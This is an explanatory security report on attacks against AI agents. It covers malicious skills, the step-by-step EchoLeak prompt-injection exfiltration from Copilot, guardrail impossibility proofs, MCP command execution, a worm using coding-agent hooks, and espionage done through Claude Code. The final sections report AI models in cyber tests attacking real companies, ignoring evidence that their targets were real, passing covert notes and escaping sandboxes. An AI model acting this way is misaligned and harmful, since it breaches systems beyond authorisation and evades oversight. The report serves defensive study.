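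The same attacker published two packages on PyPI, on 13 and 20 July. Researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within an hour. The skills stayed online for three weeks after they turned malicious, and appeared on the registry's list of trending skills. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report. The malware was similar in both places, so the difference in detection time probably comes from how many people and programs were checking each registry.

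Zenity also ran thousands of other public skills in a sandbox and watched what the agent did, as Zenity's *AI Total* describes. Zenity (2026) announced on 6 August that it had found dozens of malicious skills. More than 30% of the dangerous skills used the agent to download and run an attacker's files. One skill outside the Paperclip family had more than 250,000 installs and had gone undetected for several months.

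### How common malicious skills are

The larger studies put the share of malicious skills well below 1%. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started with 98,380 skills, selected 4,287 that looked suspicious, and confirmed 157 as malicious by checking their behaviour. *MalSkills* (2026) ran its own detector on about 150,000 skills and flagged 620. Security researchers examined each flagged skill by hand and confirmed 400 as malicious.

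According to *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026), ESET published its figures on 8 July 2026. Between March and May, the collection of skills that ESET (2026) scanned grew from 60,000 to almost 900,000. The number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000, while their share of the collection fell from about 1% to 0.3%. ESET considered roughly another 25,000 skills suspicious.

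| Source | Skills examined | Malicious | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February | 2,857 | 341 (11.9%) | Not given |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 (0.16%) | 96% of candidates not confirmed |
| *MalSkills* | about 150,000 | 400 (0.27%) | 35% of flagged skills |
| ESET, May | almost 900,000 | over 3,000 (0.3%) | Not given |

Koi's figure is so much higher because Koi examined one small registry the day after a mass upload. The other figures cover more registries, and some of their data comes from after ClawHub's clean-up. They could also be too low, because the people or programs that confirmed malicious skills never saw those the first scan missed. ESET's definition of malicious is fairly broad and includes tools for breaking into networks, which may endanger other people more than the person who installs them.

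The false-alarm figures in the table are shares of the flagged skills, whereas a false-positive rate is the share of harmless skills that a scanner flags. In *AgentTrap* (2026), a language model that reviewed skill files caught 80 of 91 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 2 of 50 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 4%. If a registry of 100,000 skills had 300 malicious ones, in line with ESET's share, a reviewer with those rates would catch about 264 of them and flag nearly 4,000 harmless skills. Only about one flag in 16 would be correct.

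Many scanners miss malicious skills or flag harmless ones. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) found that Cisco's skill scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which used different settings and samples, found that the same scanner caught only 2.5% of malicious skills and flagged 1.1% of harmless ones. No detector in that test combined a high detection rate with few false alarms on skills from unfamiliar sources.

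This helps explain the alarming figures from some registries. Holzbauer and colleagues report that scanners on ClawHub marked up to 46.8% of its skills as suspicious. When they compared 2,887 flagged skills from other sources with the software project around each one, only 15 of those flagged skills (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Even this check would probably have trouble with the Paperclip clones, because the attacker had copied a real project that matched the skills.

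The 18 MCP servers with suspicious descriptions are the best available indication of malice, though that search covered only descriptions, not harmful code. Ordinary security flaws appear to be much more common. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) analysed 10,121 servers and reported 27,123 problems. Its researchers checked a sample of 150 and confirmed 124 in a sandbox. These weaknesses do not suggest that the developers meant any harm.

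### Removal, pinning, review and renewed approval

As with models on Hugging Face, removing a skill from a registry stops only new downloads there. Zenity Labs warns that the Paperclip instructions may survive in other repositories and on sites that republish skills. According to Unit 42, some early ClawHub skills set up scheduled tasks that kept running even after users deleted the skills from their computers. Zenity found one that directed the agent to change its own standing instructions so that it would reinstall the skill.

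Owners can replace stolen passwords and cloud keys, as they could after the LiteLLM attack. A stolen cryptocurrency key is worse because nobody can cancel it, so the owner has to move the money to a new wallet before the thief takes it. Nobody can recall the emails that postmark-mcp copied, either.

Version pinning would have protected people who had pinned an early version of postmark-mcp or a copy of the Paperclip skills from before 11 July. *SkillLifeBench* (2026) tested this defence with small language models. Replacing stored skills after approval added 161 harmful outcomes in 231 paired runs, and checking each skill's hash blocked the replacements. But the benchmark also included harmful skills that their publisher later fixed, and an agent that kept its old reference ran the harmful version until it looked up the current one.

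Pinning therefore also keeps users on a bad copy until someone tells them to switch to another. It also covers only the files in the package. Both ClawHavoc and the Paperclip campaign fetched their malware from elsewhere, so the attacker could replace it without changing a pinned skill. A tool that runs on someone else's server is even harder to pin, because the server's owner decides what code runs.

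Reviewing skills before listing them can keep a recognisable attack from reaching anyone, though some malicious skills get through. ClawHub added automated scanning after the February disclosures, but between February and May Unit 42 found five malicious skills that the scanning had not blocked. Two used nearly the same fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc, and one of those had a "Pass" from ClawHub's checks. In another, the attacker had added 22 megabytes of filler to a file, making it too large for many scanners to process. *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that said they checked for them.

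A better scanner would have caught some of these, but not the Paperclip skills on 5 July, when they contained nothing harmful. To catch later changes, a registry would have to host its own copy of each skill and review every update. Even then it might miss a skill like money-radar, one of Unit 42's five, which gave financial advice and fetched its product links from the publisher's website each time. The publisher could change the recommendations without submitting an update. Review before listing also doesn't remove copies that people installed earlier, or recover data those copies have already sent.

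With renewed approval, the application asks the user again when a tool or skill changes. This could work well against a poisoned description, since the application receives the description and can compare it with the version the user approved. But the application would have to show the full text, and the user would have to read it. The Paperclip change looked like a routine installation guide, so many people would probably have accepted it.

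Comparing tool descriptions could not have revealed the harmful change in postmark-mcp, because the change was in the code. An application that also compared package files could have asked for approval again, but the user would have needed to understand the new line of code. An application cannot see the code on a remote server. Refusing an update keeps the old copy in use, which is safe only if that copy was clean, and it does not recover data that an earlier approved version already sent out.

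## EchoLeak: instructions hidden in ordinary content

An attacker could exploit EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, just by sending an email, whereas a malicious skill must first be installed. Copilot could then send company data to the attacker's server while answering an employee's unrelated question, even if she never opened the email or clicked a link. The attack required no backdoor in the model and no altered software. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and published it on 11 June, after Microsoft had fixed it.

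### From an email to a leak

Like the purchasing assistant, Copilot retrieves company material to answer an employee's question. It searches her mailbox, files, Teams chats and internal websites. Outsiders can't use Copilot at a company, but they can email the company's employees, and Copilot searches those emails too.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the attack for Aim's research team. In outline, it worked like this:

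1. The attacker sends a long email that covers many everyday office topics and repeats the same instructions under each. The more topics it covers, the more likely some part of it will match an employee's question.
2. Microsoft's classifier checks the email for prompt injection and finds nothing suspicious, because the instructions seem to address the human recipient and never mention AI.
3. The employee asks Copilot a question. Copilot retrieves part of the email along with genuine company documents.
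4. The model follows the instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information it has been given and writes it into the web address of an image in its reply. It also leaves the email out of its list of sources.
5. Copilot's output filter, which should remove links to outside websites, overlooks the link because it uses a less common format.
6. The employee's browser tries to load the image. A security policy restricts it to approved addresses, but one of these belongs to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches pages from elsewhere. The service contacts the attacker's server, and the address it requests contains the stolen data.

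An earlier version of the attack required the employee to click a link. Another went through Microsoft SharePoint and required her to accept an invitation. A version that went through Teams required neither. According to *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), she would at most have seen what looked like a broken image.

The attack still worked only if the employee asked Copilot something that brought up the email. It could also leak only what was in the model's context at that moment. Aim Security's Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, lists these contents as the chat history, any documents Copilot had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation.

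### Severity and repair

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high), according to the record for CVE-2025-32711 at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. Both assessors agreed that the attack was easy, needed no account and could expose highly confidential data. Microsoft scored it higher because it also counted a small risk to data integrity and an effect beyond the component that contained the flaw.

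The repair took about five months. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Fortune that this was very long for such a flaw, partly because of the time spent finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining the problem to them. According to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Microsoft tried a first fix in April and found related problems in May. It completed the fix on its own servers that month, which repaired the product for every customer at once.

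Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers, and CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 14 June 2025. This assurance depends mostly on Microsoft's statement. The attack hid its source, so a victim would have had little reason to report anything, and Microsoft was in the best position to look for traces.

It is less clear whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia wrote that the team knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented the attack, but Aim Security wrote on its FAQ page that companies can set Copilot to ignore external emails. That setting may have arrived with the fix, since Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's patches added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. They also describe a change that strips embedded images and the overlooked link format from incoming external content.

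### What Microsoft could close and what remained

Several of the weaknesses were conventional. The output filter didn't catch a link format it should have recognised, and a programmer can add the format and test it. The approved list included a service that would fetch any address on request, and Microsoft could restrict the service or remove it from the list. Each fault was in a specific place and could be fixed with little effect on users. With these faults fixed, the same email could still have influenced Copilot's answer, but it could not have sent the data to the attacker this way.

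The classifier is harder to repair. Microsoft can train it on the EchoLeak email and many variations, but a request to compile some project files looks much the same whether a colleague or an attacker wrote it. Detecting such emails is difficult, though Ravia does not consider it impossible.

The general cause of prompt injection remained: the model received the stranger's email in the same stream of text as the employee's question, and it followed an instruction in the email. Gruss called this the basic design flaw and expected a lasting solution to require either new controls around agents or a new design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data.

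The flaw extends beyond Copilot. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a blog post named after Ravia's report, describes EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. A year later, in June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed another case in Copilot, SearchLeak, in which one click on a genuine microsoft.com link could expose emails, calendar entries and files, as The Next Web reports. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the chain began with a prompt injected through a search term in the link's address. Microsoft fixed that chain too, as CVE-2026-42824. Closing the EchoLeak chain had left room for another, though SearchLeak is not evidence that the earlier fix failed, because it used a different way in and needed a click.

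### Why databases have a cleaner remedy

The CVE record lists EchoLeak under a broad category for programs that fail to neutralise "special elements" in text. That category fits the link, which depended on formatting symbols, but it fits the email less well because the email's instructions were ordinary English and contained no such elements.

SQL injection shows the difference. Suppose a purchasing website lets visitors search for a supplier by name. A carelessly written program pastes the name between quotation marks inside a database command. If a visitor types a quotation mark followed by commands of their own, the database treats the mark as the end of the name and runs the rest.

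The usual remedy is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the data separately. The command has a placeholder where the name belongs, so the database treats whatever the visitor typed as a name to look up. This works without anyone having to recognise an attack, and a supplier called O'Brien can still appear in the results despite the apostrophe.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns against expecting prompt injection to have the same remedy as SQL injection. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that a database handles commands and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can label untrusted text, train the model to give it less weight, or scan it for attacks. These measures can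 make an attack harder, but they try to add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't enforce.

David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. He proposes treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers should therefore try to reduce both the likelihood of an attack and the harm it could do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may not be a good use of a language model.

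His argument is persuasive about current models, but it doesn't prove that every future design will have the same weakness. Part of the difficulty is that people sometimes want an assistant to follow instructions in the content it reads, whereas a database never needs to treat a supplier's name as a command. An employee may ask her assistant to follow the packing instructions in a supplier's email, and an assistant that could never act on anything in an email would be less useful.

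### What developers measure

AI developers now train models to resist prompt injection and publish some of the results. OpenAI reports results for direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, separately from those for indirect attacks like EchoLeak. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's August figures for GPT-5.6. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the robustness scores OpenAI published for GPT-6 Sol in October, which the table gives as failure rates.

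The figures for Anthropic's Claude models come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and two VentureBeat articles, on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Very strong attacks by the firm Gray Swan | 4.7% with 1 attempt, 33.6% with 10, 63% with 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 0% in 200 attempts |
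| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% with 1 attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, no added safeguards | 31.5% per attempt |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, with safeguards | 0.5% per attempt |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct | about 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect | 3.77% |
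| GPT-6 Sol | Direct | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect | 2.87% |

These figures can't be used to rank the two companies because their tests differed. According to VentureBeat, in the spring of 2026 Anthropic tested four kinds of environment against an attacker that adapted its attempts, while OpenAI reported one score for attacks it already knew. Results also depend heavily on the attacker's skill. OpenAI found that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a public competition, compared with 13% for human testers.

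Repeated attempts matter too, since someone who can send one email can usually send a hundred. Attacks on Opus 4.5 had a 4.7% success rate for a single attempt and a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If attempts were independent, the latter figure would be 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰, or about 99%, so they evidently are not, and some situations resist attack much better than others. The one-attempt rate therefore badly understates the danger, although treating attempts as independent would exaggerate it.

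Willison (2026) discusses an encouraging result from outside the laboratories, in which an email assistant running on Opus 4.6 withstood 6,000 attempts to extract a secret. He takes this as a sign that the developers' training works, but still advises against relying on it where an attack could cause irreversible damage. If those attempts had been independent and typical of future ones, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.05%, at 95% confidence. It is much weaker evidence about how the assistant would fare against an attacker with a new method.

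A particular company's chance of suffering a breach also depends on how often attackers try and what the assistant can access, so none of these percentages measures that chance.

### A proof modelled on Gödel

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev claims to show that the failure rate can never reach zero for every possible attack. His proof, which *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026, extends Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that no fixed, finite set of rules can establish every truth of mathematics. Vassilev uses a later version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs.

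The proof begins with a policy, Π, that divides prompts into acceptable and unacceptable. Γ is the set of all unacceptable prompts. The guardrails are a checker, C, which takes a statement T and a proposed proof p and returns 1 only if T is true and p proves it.

The argument assumes that prompts can be of any length and that everything an AI system does is computation. It also needs Γ to be infinite. Vassilev argues that it is, because anyone can put a harmless sentence in front of a forbidden prompt and get a longer forbidden prompt. The theorem then states that for every checker there is a true statement T such that C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p. In other words, the checker can never confirm that truth. The proof has five steps:

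1. Choose a large number n. For a forbidden prompt x, let T be the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
2. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Γ is infinite, so T must be true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Write a program that goes through forbidden prompts and possible proofs in order of length. It stops when the checker accepts a proof of T for some prompt x, and then outputs x.
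4. This program is short. Most of it stays the same whatever n is, and writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits. If the fixed part takes a million bits and n is ten million, the whole program takes about 1,000,024 bits, far fewer than n.
5. If the program ever stopped, it would be a program shorter than n that outputs x, although the checker had just confirmed that no such program exists. It therefore never stops, so the checker never accepts a proof of T for any forbidden prompt. By step 2, some of those statements are true.

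Vassilev concludes from this that any policy will let some adversarial prompts through. NIST announced the result in June 2026 as proof that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts".

### Whether the argument reaches guardrails

The five steps are a sound outline of Chaitin's theorem, provided the checker never accepts a false statement. The problem is the conclusion, because the truth that the checker can't confirm is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt. A guardrail has to decide whether the prompt breaks the policy, which it can do without knowing anything about program lengths.

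Suppose a policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, so the theorem applies, and no checker can confirm how complex most of them are. Yet an ordinary text search blocks every one. The policy would be a poor one, since it blocks history questions and misses synonyms, but it shows that the proof does not establish that every finite set of guardrails can be evaded.

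Vassilev also offers a version for real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. This version has an additional problem when n is large enough, because programs of n bits or fewer can then output every forbidden prompt that fits, and T is false for all of them. Vassilev's proof treats this case as satisfying the theorem because the checker doesn't confirm T, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't confirm. In principle, a complete table could list every prompt of limited length and mark it as allowed or forbidden. There are far too many possible prompts for anyone to build such a table, but that is a practical obstacle unrelated to Gödel.

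The practical conclusion may still be right for policies about meaning. Vassilev describes attackers who hide a harmful request in a poem, a role-play, a picture made of text characters or a gradually escalating conversation. He also cites a competition in which attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded. This evidence and the measured rates are better reasons to expect new attacks than the theorem is.

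A set of guardrails that keeps growing is still finite on any given day. If the theorem did apply to guardrails, it would apply again after each update, just as adding an unprovable truth to a system of axioms produces a larger system with its own unprovable truths. Automating the updates wouldn't help, because the updating program and its rules would together form one larger checker. The argument doesn't cover people who keep inventing new rules, but an attacker only has to get past the rules in force at the time of the attack.

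Updates are still useful. NIST reports that Vassilev recommends continually searching for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails, and preparing to recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make attacks cost more than attackers can afford. An update can remove the attacks that are easiest to find, even if infinitely many others remain. The theorem can't be used to measure that improvement, because it gives no failure rate and no method for finding the prompts that get through.

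### When a perfect guard exists

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) addresses the question more directly. It considers a guard that examines a model's outputs. The policy is the set of forbidden outputs, and the guard is a program that always answers "block" or "pass". A perfect guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. A guard can meet the first requirement by blocking everything or the second by passing everything, but meeting both is difficult.

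They prove that if a model could produce any finite text, a perfect guard exists exactly when the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can always determine in finite time whether a given output violates it.

One direction of the proof is simple, because such an algorithm can serve as the guard. For the other direction, suppose someone has a perfect guard and wants to classify a text. They run the model on each combination of prompt and random choices until it produces that text, which must eventually happen because the model can produce any text. They then use the guard to determine whether the text is forbidden, so a perfect guard gives them the algorithm.

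If a policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, a list of corrections could fix them all, and the guard plus the list would be a perfect guard, which can't exist. Extending a guardrail to correct any finite number of errors therefore still leaves infinitely many. A guard that lets nothing forbidden through must also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

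Some policies that people might want are undecidable in this idealised setting, such as one that forbids all programs that would perform a harmful action when run. Suppose a program runs a second program and deletes a disk only if the second one finishes. To classify the first program, the guard would have to know whether the second ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for all programs. Amer and colleagues extend the argument to a recipient who carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They caution that an agent that reads documents is not automatically such a recipient, so the result alone does not prove that prompt injection is unsolvable.

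Like Vassilev's theorem, this one gives no failure rate. It counts possible outputs rather than how often they occur, so infinitely many mistakes can all involve texts that a model almost never produces. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed pattern of ordinary use, a guard can block every forbidden output while wrongly blocking permitted ones as rarely as desired. It does this by allowing only the permitted texts from a finite list that covers nearly everything people see. Compiling that list may be impossible in practice.

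An attacker doesn't follow the pattern of ordinary use, so Amer and colleagues give a separate formula for the risk:

expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the chance that a given use comes from an attacker, σ is the chance that the attack gets past the guard, and λ is the smallest loss a successful attack would cause. Suppose one use in 10,000 is an attack, 3% of attacks succeed and each success costs at least $1 million. The expected loss is then at least $3 per use, or $3 million over a million uses. The values of α, σ and λ don't come from the theorem. Developers' tests estimate σ for the attackers they tried, and the organisation has to estimate α and λ.

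Some narrow policies can be enforced exactly. A program can check for a fixed list of banned phrases without error. If every output has a maximum length, a perfect guard exists in principle, though finding it may be impractical. A monitor that sees every action an agent attempts, and can block each one, can also prevent any action on a fixed list, such as sending an email to an outside address. It doesn't have to judge the text that led to the action.

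Copilot already had a narrow rule of this kind, which let the browser load images only from approved addresses. The browser followed that rule in the EchoLeak attack, but the data still got out because one of the approved addresses would fetch a page from anywhere.

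## Harm from functions working as designed

The Teams service that carried data out in the EchoLeak attack was working as designed when it fetched a page on request. In 2026 a public dispute arose over a similar function, which MCP uses to start programs on a computer. In *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, the security company OX Security called it a critical vulnerability. Anthropic, which created MCP, called the behaviour "expected" and did not change it.

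### How MCP starts a local program

Many MCP servers run on the same computer as the application that uses them, so the application has to start them. Anthropic's software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to build MCP applications, include a function for this. The developer supplies a command, such as one that runs a Python script. The SDK runs the command as a new process and exchanges messages with that process through standard input and output, a program's basic text channels. This method is called stdio in MCP's documentation.

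The function runs any command it receives. If the command starts an MCP server, the application connects to it. If the command deletes files instead, the SDK returns an error only after the files are gone. OX Security found the same behaviour in the SDKs for every programming language. It is harmless when the developer writes a fixed command into the program, but dangerous when the application takes the command from a user or from a file that an outsider can alter.

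OX found many applications that did so. LangFlow, an open-source AI tool owned by IBM, let people add an MCP server without logging in, and more than 915 copies were reachable from the public internet. Letta AI's website offered only connections to remote servers, but the software behind it also accepted stdio. The researchers altered an outgoing request and ran a command on Letta's production servers. In the code editor Windsurf, the AI agent could edit the file that lists MCP servers. A prompt injection made the agent add an entry, and the editor ran the entry's command without asking the user.

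OX put the exposure at more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* treats the download figure as an unverified estimate. These totals don't show how many installations let an outsider choose the command. OX's demonstrations are stronger evidence, because its researchers ran commands on six live platforms.

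### Who should make it safe

OX wanted the flaw fixed at the source. It had already made more than 30 separate disclosures, and every new product built on the SDKs could repeat the mistake. Its table of ten affected products lists three as patched: Bisheng, DocsGPT and LiteLLM (where the flaw was separate from the malicious releases of March). A fourth had a warning, and the flaws in the other six had only been reported. SecurityWeek describes more than ten vulnerabilities as patched, which doesn't match that table.

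Flowise, another affected product, especially supports OX's argument because its developers knew about the danger. They permitted only certain commands and removed special characters, but one permitted command had an option for running any other command, and the researchers got past the filter in a single step. It seems optimistic to expect every team to filter commands safely when a team that was trying to be careful did not.

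However, an application can't use a local server without starting a process, according to the security vendor Penligent. The MCP specification openly states that the application launches the server as a subprocess, according to the security company Cantina. ARMO, another security company, considers stdio no more dangerous than installing a software package, Patch Day Alert reports. Most programming languages have a function that runs any command, and if a developer passes a stranger's text to it, the mistake is in the application. The application's developer can tell whether a command came from a stranger, which the SDK has no way to check.

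OX reports that Anthropic considered the design a secure default and held developers responsible for checking input. According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, Anthropic's only word on the record was "expected". Other companies took the same position. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post, quotes LangChain, the maker of a popular AI framework, as placing the responsibility on application authors. The post also says that Anthropic updated its security document after OX's first report to advise caution with stdio.

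OX suggested that the SDK require developers to switch on a clearly labelled "dangerous mode" before running arbitrary commands. This would remove no features and would warn developers who hadn't noticed the risk, though a developer in a hurry could switch it on and forget it. OX also suggested letting users choose only from a list of commands that the developer had approved. That is safer, but Flowise shows that the list has to specify the whole command, not just the program's name. Users could then no longer add servers that the developer hadn't anticipated, which many of them want to do.

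MCP's own guidance relies partly on user confirmation. According to the identity company Auth0, a November 2025 update required applications to ask before installing or running a local server. MCP's *Security Best Practices* requires an application with one-click setup to show the full command, warn that it will run code and wait for approval. This suits a code editor, where the person who approves the command owns the computer, but it would not have protected LangFlow, where the person submitting the command could be the attacker. The guidance also recommends running local servers in a sandbox with few privileges, which limits the damage even when someone approves a bad command.

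### The Miasma worm

Coding agents also start programs that a project's files specify. Developers often store settings for these tools alongside their code. These can include instructions for the agent and hooks, which are commands the tool runs at a set moment, such as the start of a session. A team can use a hook to give everyone the same working environment, but an attacker who can change the project can use a hook to run malware on the team's computers.

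According to Hive Security, a worm (self-spreading malware) called Mini Shai-Hulud was already using Claude Code's session-start hooks on 19 May 2026, when it compromised 323 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. The related Miasma worm appeared ten days later. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes how an attacker changed five GitHub projects on 3 June, labelling the change a routine dependency update. The change added a 4.3-megabyte file and settings that made five developer tools run it automatically, but updated no dependencies.

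Two days later the campaign reached Microsoft through a contributor's compromised account. Kurmi's *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* reports that the malware stole credentials when a developer opened the affected project in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor or VS Code. GitHub disabled 73 repositories across four Microsoft organisations. Kurmi describes a malicious change to one of them, so not all 73 were necessarily infected.

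Phoenix Security's *Miasma. The Worm That Lives Inside Your AI Tools* notes that the worm exploits no product vulnerability and has no CVE. Training models to resist prompt injection wouldn't stop this route, because hooks run without the model's agreement. Makers of coding tools could remove hooks in an update, but teams would lose automatic setup. A less disruptive change would be for the tools to ask users before running commands from an unfamiliar project. As with updated skills, the tools would need to ask again whenever the commands changed. Many developers would still have approved commands from a Microsoft project.

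Hive Security warns that the worm could also alter the agent's settings on a developer's machine and publish infected packages through any npm account it could reach. Disabling the repository leaves those settings in place, so the developer has to clean them as well as replace any stolen credentials. On 9 June someone published what appeared to be the worm's full toolkit. It supports attacks on 15 coding agents, so a new default in one would leave the others exposed. Phoenix Security attributes the release to TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM compromise, while the risk-intelligence company Dataminr calls the publisher unknown.

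### An espionage campaign by a paying customer

Confirmation steps rely on the user wanting to prevent harm. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign in which the users were the attackers. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Anthropic identified them as a Chinese state-sponsored group and said that Claude had carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. That figure measures Claude's share of the work, not how many of the break-ins succeeded.

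The attackers got past Claude's safety training by presenting the work as defensive security testing. This was plausible because professional testers also map networks, look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. The difference is whether the network's owner has agreed, which an agent usually can't check from the conversation. A model that refused all such work to stop spies would also be unable to help companies test their own defences.

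An Anthropic team that investigates misuse detected and disrupted the campaign. A provider that runs its own model can ban an account without restricting other customers. But it has to recognise the pattern of misuse first, and by then the agent may have entered several networks. A banned customer may also return under another name, or divide the work among several models so that each request looks harmless. A ban can't retrieve stolen data, and there is no account to ban when someone runs downloaded weights on their own computer.

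Providers also try to restrict the riskiest help to people they have checked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes classifiers on its generally released models that block users from developing malware and writing offensive exploits. Selected partners get models with fewer of these restrictions. OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. These schemes preserve more legitimate work than refusing everyone would, but honest researchers outside them may lose useful help, and a trusted user could still lie.

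### Tests that reached real companies

An AI system can also cause harm when nobody is attacking it. Developers test how well their models can hack, partly to decide what safeguards to add before release. A common test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model runs without its ordinary safeguards because they would hide what it can do.

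Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during these evaluations. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which built the test environments. None of the prompts limited where the models could look for the flag. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January.

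| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of production data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, which 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
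| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after being unable to abort its task | Not yet assessed in the same depth |

Anthropic first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what people intend), but its explanation changed between July and September. A closer investigation found that the models had reasoned in a biased way, dismissing evidence that the internet was real, and had pursued the task recklessly. The researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, with edits that made it clearer that the environment was not simulated. The model mentioned possible real harm more often but still took offensive actions,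 and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it usually continued when the researchers reran that test.

Closing the internet connection was easy and removed no legitimate use, because the tests were supposed to run offline. Anthropic believes it would have prevented all four incidents. But it would not have made the models less reckless, and removing their ability to hack would have defeated the purpose of the tests. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Those models always correctly stated first that the environment was simulated, so the figures may not predict their behaviour elsewhere.

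Anthropic suggested in July that clear limits in the prompt would probably have kept the models off the internet. Opus 4.7 did attack much less often when reruns included clues that it had no authorisation. But OpenAI reports that the prompt in a UK AI Security Institute test identified the networks the models could attack and named several systems they could not. The institute still found 19 events, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another laboratory's models.

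### OpenAI's July incident

The July break-in at Hugging Face, which began with a malicious dataset, also resulted from a cybersecurity test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible. The break-in involved coding flaws as well as functions working as designed, and OpenAI had patched some of the flaws beforehand.

The tests ran in sandboxes without direct internet access. OpenAI hosted a copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package store, to let the models install software, and gave the agents a shared login. In May, during training, agents began saving files there as notes to one another. OpenAI confirms that this required no vulnerability, because the login allowed it. By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that made Artifactory fetch web pages for them, and in June they used another flaw to become administrators. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the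 staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

Heavy use by the agents caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI then took the installation offline, removed the shared login from new work, blocked the vulnerable routes and reported the administrator flaw to JFrog. Tests resumed on 7 July. The next day agents were passing notes again, this time in folder names, and had regained internet access through a separate, previously unknown flaw. Between 10 and 13 July they found exposed Hugging Face credentials, ran code on 41 of the company's dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's security team noticed suspicious activity on 19 July.

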